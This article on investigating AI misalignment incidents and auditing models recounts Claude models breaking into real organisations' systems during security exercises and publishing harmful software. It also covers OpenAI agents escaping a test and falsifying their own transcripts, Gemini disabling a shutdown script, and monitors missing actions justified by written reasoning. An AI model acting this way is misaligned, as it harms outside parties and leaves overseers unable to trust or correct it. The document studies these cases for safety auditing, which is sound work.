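On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August the company discovered a fourth incident, dating from January. All four happened during security exercises in which Claude had to find information hidden on a fictional company's machine. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

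The seriousness of these incidents depends partly on what the models thought was happening. Mistaking real companies for part of an exercise would be a bad error, but recognizing that they were real and carrying on would be much more worrying. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures, mainly because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated.

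Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment in September. Its researchers wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on its statements. They now saw two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The table shows what each method revealed about it.

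| Method | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Read its written reasoning | It treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet after 1% of actions, described it as part of a simulation after 72%, and ignored the question after 27%. |
| Show the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one item at a time | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. |
| Pause the transcript and ask about real-world effects | It acknowledged possible effects in up to 88% of answers soon after settling on its plan, but in almost none for a long stretch later. |
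| Describe the answer as a private note | It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, up from 13%. |
| Add evidence that the systems were real, then rerun the model from just before it committed to the plan | It wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went on acting outside the exercise in about 45% either way. |
| Compare activations with those that usually precede hedging words | Words such as "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in similar sentences used as a control. |
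| Describe activations with an NLA | For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the description indicated that it was real. |

Most of the evidence comes from the first five methods, which need no access to activations. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 easily recognised the signs of a real system, so the model was capable of it. During the exercise, however, it explained the same signs away, and stronger evidence affected its writing more than its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that a host was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

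The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last in its context, but only 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns followed it.

#### What the activations added

Unlike the transcripts alone, the last two rows of the table suggest that the model may have had doubts while writing with confidence. The comparison with hedging words uses the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive. That assessment is fair, because hedging words registered at 8.2% of positions even in the control sentences, about 70% of the rate in the sentences of interest.

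The NLA result needs a control of the same kind. Some of its descriptions may also use "real" to mean "working". One was that a real payment page had loaded, which could just as naturally describe a convincing page in a simulation. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the exercise, where a model that calls its surroundings simulated is correct. If the NLA were run on those transcripts and about 19% of the relevant actions still produced a description of something real, the result from the incident would mean very little.

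The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, for example that the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions may only summarise the answer, because the answer itself argued for continuing.

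The second incident involved an unreleased research model, which spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. It treated 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy put the share at 66%. Here the activations were mostly consistent with the model's written reasoning. Apart from one point where the NLA indicated rationalisation, the researchers found no sign that the model had withheld doubts or held an unstated belief that the systems were real. This negative result is useful because it shows that the tools don't indicate a hidden belief every time someone looks for one.

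When asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, this model said no in 225 of 300 answers, yet it continued the task in 210 of those 225. The NLA repeatedly indicated rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and never reliably did so in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference is weak evidence if the model stopped in only the other 15 answers, because a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no cases among 15 answers almost half the time.

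Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the third incident, wrote openly that it had reached a real company's website, and assumed that the company was part of the exercise, so there was less for its activations to reveal. When questioned later, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Adding evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which it engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The reruns showed what affected the model's behaviour without anyone reading its activations.

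The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has examined it less closely. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, but nearly always treated the machines it reached as part of the exercise. It repeatedly tried to abandon the task, which is one reason Anthropic considers this incident less worrying.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how much it had believed the situation was fictional.

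#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. Anthropic also expanded its pre-release tests to include exercises with no legitimate solution. It concluded that leaving certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training had been a mistake. A version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

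These decisions would probably have been the same without the activation readings, because the transcripts, reruns and training comparison were enough to support them. The readings mattered more for the question of honesty, on which Anthropic still hasn't reached a firm conclusion.

### Why developers want more than written reasoning

The incidents exposed a weakness in monitors that read what a model writes. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, itself a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning in the transcript led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, it flagged about 50%.

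Models can also tamper with the records of what they did. Henry describes the investigation of another incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

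Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in models that don't tamper with anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor can catch a plan in the written reasoning only if the model needs to write the plan down.

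Evaluation awareness also makes the tests less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which counts only transcripts where the readings connected the awareness to a choice. If both are roughly right, auditors can seldom assume that such a model believes a test is real use, and they need a way to find out when its suspicion affects its behavior.

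### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December, Lindsey described how Anthropic's interpretability team had responded. For years the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together, but this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

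The team's priorities include monitoring for misalignment that the model does not put into words, in both training and deployment, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, as in the security incidents, and explaining them to the public. Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision, and that interpretability is a natural way to study both. The team will also continue basic research on how models think and how training generalises. This research has practical use because alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

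Translating activations into text has proved easier than producing a complete explanation, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they do not yet meet Amodei's goal for 2027.

The judgement fits the NLAs' record of invented details. Such a monitor can still be useful as a second line of defence if it catches cases that a reader of the written reasoning would miss. The incidents suggest that it might, but Anthropic's researchers examined those transcripts knowing that something had gone wrong. A monitor in production has to find the few bad runs among millions of ordinary ones, so even a small false-alarm rate would create a lot of work.

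Amodei's warning about training models to look good to interpretability tools also applies to these monitors, though correcting a batch of mistranslated data carries little of that risk.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also uses activations to monitor its models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system for internal traffic that begins with activation probes. A model then reviews the activity, an AI agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond to what remains. Probes take little enough compute to run first, but if the later stages receive only what the probes flag, anything the probes miss will go unreviewed.

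OpenAI has published no comparable reading of activations for the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of these words in either. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either.

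Henry builds probes himself, so he has reason to think that their absence mattered. But he concedes that current tools might not have helped much, and cites Google DeepMind's view that most of them struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments. OpenAI's report suggests a simpler remedy, which is to monitor written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring, which was not running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

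Google DeepMind seems to have published no audit or incident investigation of a Gemini model that relies on activations. In its best-known investigation, of Gemini 2.5 Pro disabling a shutdown script, researchers read the model's written reasoning and changed the prompt. Nanda has said his team also looked through Gemini 3's training transcripts and found "a lot of weird stuff", but that too involves reading text.

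He did foresee the need for investigations like Anthropic's. In December 2025, he argued that if a model planted a security flaw in important code, people would respond properly only to a rigorous account of what had happened and why, since the model might merely have been confused. He expected interpretability to make good progress on such questions. In the security incidents nine months later, investigators made good progress through careful behavioural experiments but rather little by reading activations.

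### What cases without known answers can show

An auditor should hope for findings like the faulty translations in Opus 4.6's training data. The NLA led the researchers to evidence they could check, and the translations would have been a defect whatever was happening inside the model. If the bank's auditor saw descriptions of retired customers who need reassurance, they could likewise search the advisers' transcripts for undeserved compliments.

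There is no record of whether a model suspected a test against which to check readings of its evaluation awareness, and these readings are better for comparing situations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test. Steering adds evidence about how evaluation awareness affects behaviour, although the size of the effect varies with the steering direction and strength chosen.

It is even harder to establish what Mythos 5 believed at a particular moment. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and about what the evidence showed. They could compare the readings with the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions and its behaviour in reruns, but none of these shows definitively what it believed. Agreement between them makes a conclusion more plausible only if they don't share the same error. For instance, an NLA that picks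 up the text the model is writing is not an independent check on that text.

These cases don't establish a detection rate either. Developers choose which investigations to publish, and outsiders don't know how many suspicions from an NLA were never confirmed. A handful of successes could come from a tool that usually finds the cause or from one that rarely does.

The incidents provide one rough check on an audit's accuracy. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 before release did not warn that misalignment this severe was present. The company had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within its scope. Access to activations alone would not have solved that problem, because a tool can read only the activations a model produces in the situations someone tries. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with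 METR, not by reading activations. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged, and no further case of similar severity was found.

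## Writing the safety argument and having outsiders check it

After its audit, the bank has probe scores, patching results and a detection rate from planted flaws, but it still has to decide whether customers should use the chatbot. It can connect these results to the decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides one top claim into sub-claims that together imply it. Each sub-claim rests on evidence or on an assumption. A good case also lists the findings that would defeat it, so that critics know what to look for.

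### From sketches to full cases

In 2024, Anthropic sketched three hypothetical safety cases for models capable enough to undermine their own evaluations. One relied on sparse autoencoders or similar interpretability tools to look for signs of sabotage in a model's activations. Another relied on safeguards that should work even if the model is misaligned, and the third on an analysis of the model's incentives. Anthropic presented the cases as illustrations, not policy, and conceded that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

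Anthropic first attempted a complete safety case in 2025, as a pilot exercise on the misalignment risks of its existing models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4, covering nine pathways to catastrophic harm. One lesson was that the usual argument, based on a model's capabilities, its alignment and the controls around it, did not fit current models well. They could already do a good deal of damage without monitoring, so a developer could hardly argue that they were too weak to be dangerous.

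Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. The one closest to an audit finding is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". The report supports this claim with experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, the training that these models actually received, and Anthropic's assessment of their alignment. It rates each of these as showing only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they would fail for different reasons. If models had learned to behave well in tests, both the experience with earlier models and the new assessment could be wrong. The report lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

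Anthropic's case also includes claims about whether safeguards would limit the harm if a model turned out to be misaligned, so its conclusion does not depend entirely on the audit.

### A worked case for the bank

Suppose the bank wants to claim that its chatbot has no hidden objective that would make it sabotage customers. Sabotage means knowingly giving them worse advice than it could, for instance to push them towards the bank's most profitable funds. The table sets out a case loosely based on the 2024 interpretability sketch.

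| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Can current tools support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The audit included situations in which the objective would affect the advice. | Varied conversations, some with steering against test awareness | A trigger that nobody tried | Partly |
| 2. Whenever the chatbot sabotages a customer, its activations contain a readable sign of it. | Such signs in models with planted sabotage | Sabotage that depends on components the tools do not capture | No |
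| 3. The auditors would notice the sign. | Detection rates on planted flaws | Natural flaws that are harder to spot | Partly |
| 4. Every alarm had a harmless cause. | Patching, reruns and checks of the training data | An explanation that sounds right but fails a test | Yes, one alarm at a time |
| 5. Nobody trained the chatbot to look good to the tools. | Training records | Repeated adjustments after each audit | No, but records can |
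| 6. Customers use the version that the auditors examined. | A comparison of the weight files | A later edit | No, but a file comparison can |

The second sub-claim is the weakest because it covers every form sabotage might take. Planted examples can show that some sabotage leaves a sign, but not that all of it does.

Casper and colleagues suggest that one way to argue that a model lacks a behaviour is to show that it lacks information the behaviour requires. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to flatter the two groups differently. This is a good approach for some biases, although a classifier can fail because it is a poor classifier. It does not help with sabotage, because a chatbot would need to know what the customer wants and which advice would be good to give bad advice on purpose, and it needs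 to know the same things to do its job.

The third sub-claim depends on feature readings staying stable when customers reword their requests. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. In one example, a synonym changed the dominant features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have approved a dangerous request. For sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, about 15 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20 after a single synonym change in the worst layer, and about 10 did after a full rephrasing. In GPT-2, only about two did after the rephrasing. Some of this instability may come from the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-synonym changes.

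The first three sub-claims determine how likely the audit is to detect a hidden objective. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the audit included a situation in which the objective acts, an 80% chance that this leaves a readable sign, and a 60% chance that the auditors notice the sign. The detection rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24%. If the risk of a hidden objective was 10% before the audit and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a clean result lowers the risk only to 8.2%. Even if the auditors noticed every readable sign, a clean result would lower it only to 6.6%, because there would still be a 50% chance that the audit included no situation in which the objective acts.

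These numbers are invented, but with similar ones the bank could claim only that it had found no such objectives in a search likely to find about a quarter of them. Like Anthropic, it should add a fallback, such as having a human adviser review any recommendation to move a large sum.

### Proving how a model performs

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than any search, because it can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how understanding a model can make such a proof shorter. The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

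There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a model on all of them and establish its exact accuracy. This averaged 99.92%. But every extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64. The researchers wanted a cheaper calculation C on the model's weights, together with an argument that its result can never be too high:

C(weights) ≤ the model's true accuracy

They first worked out how the models solve the task. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Because attention mixes its inputs in proportions that sum to one, a model that handles certain simple inputs correctly must also handle mixtures of them. For example, the proof can skip 10, 20, 50, 30 if the model answers correctly on 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30 and a few similar inputs.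 The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group similar cases and assume the worst of each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

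The guarantee weakens because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose two components add to the score of the right answer. On one kind of input they add 3 and 1, and on another they add 1 and 3. The total is always 4, but a proof that bounds each component separately can guarantee only 1 + 1 = 2. The better estimates in the third row of the table avoid some of this loss by keeping related quantities together. In a large model, small errors that mostly cancel in practice could add up in the worst case until the proof guarantees nothing. Even for these tiny models, some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero.

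The proof also tests the explanation. Gross and colleagues found that when their simplified account matched a model more closely, proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations obtained by other methods.

An auditor who wanted to rule out sabotage this way would face two problems besides the size of the model. First, the method needs a formal definition of the behaviour, and there is no formula for bad financial advice as there is for the largest of four numbers. Second, an average can hide a rare trigger. A saboteur might need only one wrong answer, and an accuracy of 99.92% still leaves about 13,000 among the 16.8 million inputs.

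#### Later extensions

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers. In principle, this would work for any model that has a crosscoder, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about a whole model. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron, because the proof has to allow for their interactions. Training the crosscoder to avoid such interactions helped. In one layer of a 33-million-parameter model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without this training.

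Ladner and Althoff aim for a different guarantee: a proven limit on how far an interpretability tool's reconstruction can differ from a model's real activations over a whole range of rewordings. For one GPT-2 layer, retraining the sparse autoencoder for this purpose cut the limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay active, and they had to treat each layer separately because the method does not yet scale to a full model.

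Other researchers certify parts of a model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple reference program, but only for a declared set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about attention from one input to a neighbourhood around it, but its multi-layer results cover at most four layers of an artificial transformer. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described work on proofs and verified circuits as limited to small models, so the bank's case has to rest on tests for now.

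### What outsiders need to see

A bank that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion, so customers and regulators have reason to want someone else to check it. How much an outsider can check depends on their access. The table shows the levels of access that Casper and colleagues distinguish, applied to the bank's case.

| Access | What it adds | Use in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
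| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Looking for conversations that produce bad advice |
| Grey-box | Limited internal information, such as token probabilities | Guiding that search |
| De facto white-box | Interpretability, fine-tuning and attacks on activations, without a copy of the weights | Checking sub-claims 2 to 4 |
| White-box | The same, with full access to the weights | Also confirming which version the auditors examined |
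| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own tests | Checking whether anyone trained against the tools |

An auditor who has only the weights could miss a serious weakness in the safety case, because the weights include no record of how the bank adjusted its training after each audit.

Access to activations can also help with the first sub-claim. If an auditor cannot find a prompt that triggers sabotage, they can search for a change to the activations that does. Casper and colleagues argue that a model that withstands such attacks deserves more confidence, because some failures are easier to find this way than through prompts. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because real conversations may never produce the same activations.

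#### Security objections

Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which other people might then misuse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists lower risk as an advantage of black-box audits. Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce the extra risk to roughly that of common existing practices, and propose technical, physical and legal safeguards.

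The technical option is de facto white-box access through an interface. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, use these to write their tests, and submit the tests to be run on the real model and data. The interface needs careful design because returning both a layer's activations and their products with the weights might let an auditor with enough examples solve for the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

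Auditors could also work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards could be modelled on financial auditing, where contracts bind auditors to confidentiality and US law restricts conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors. That seems a fair reply to concerns about leaks, at least for auditors who accept the same restrictions as staff. The harder problem is that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it.

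### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much the result of an outside check depends on these arrangements. In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the argument was coherent, but could not independently check the measurements behind it. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

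A reviewer who mostly reads can still find real faults in a safety case, including inadequate grounds for a correct conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument used a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence from elsewhere, including its own evaluations.

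In November, METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check this judgement. In a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

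As METR gets deeper access, its readers have to take more on trust. They can still reasonably rely on its conclusions if METR has the right skills, had enough access and was free to publish bad news. A published review should state these facts about METR and its contract as clearly as its findings.

Working with outsiders can also make a company check its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic found the fourth security incident, which it had missed in its first search, while gathering transcripts for METR.

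### Terms for independent evaluators

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also said that evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, which removes the main weakness of the earlier review.

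Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei's plan still lets Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks any such right defeats the purpose. This goes too far, because some details would help attackers or competitors. But a company that decides for itself what counts as proprietary has wide discretion, and the November redactions show how much of the evidence can be removed.

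Critics also worry about evaluators who work inside the company every day. Chiodo expects them to make friends with the staff and become reluctant to criticise, though he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. It is hard to give them that access without risking that reluctance. Rotating evaluators between companies or paying them from a common fund might help. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this work has no settled funding system and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses deploy AI, will also evaluate Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic will have to explain how that arrangement meets its own standard of independence.

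Models may respond differently to insiders. Krywko reports an August study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which models gave more cautious answers when they inferred that the user worked at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but evaluators with company accounts should check whether the models behave differently with ordinary users.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given outsiders access, joining Anthropic in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's access was narrower in an important respect during the later investigation of OpenAI's agents. It could not run the main model involved, so it could not read the model's activations or, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5, repeat the model's decisions under changed conditions.

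### What the rules require

No rule now in force in the EU or the United States appears to require evidence from inside a model. The EU goes furthest on access. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This power does not oblige every developer to provide evidence from inside its models.

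The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, with adequate access and resources. Developers are exempt if, for example, the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Adequate access can include a model's activations, but a developer could probably satisfy the code with behavioural tests alone.

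California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. Those audits compare how often the tools select people from different groups, which an auditor can calculate from the outcomes without seeing the model.

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. The proposals include the Frontier Act and a leaked draft from Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes as a variation on the act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The objections he discusses concern how hard it would be for the government to block a dangerous model and how much state law the draft would override. Neither issue depends on whether evaluators can read activations. AI companies have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators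 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but a pledge to work with them does not settle what they may examine.

If the bank wants white-box evidence, it will therefore have to ask for it in its contract with the auditor. It is well placed to do so because it fine-tuned an open model and holds the weights, the training transcripts and the earlier version. A bank that rented a closed model could offer an auditor little more than its own prompts and records. Diakopoulos says more generally that when a company builds on another developer's model, auditors may need access from both.
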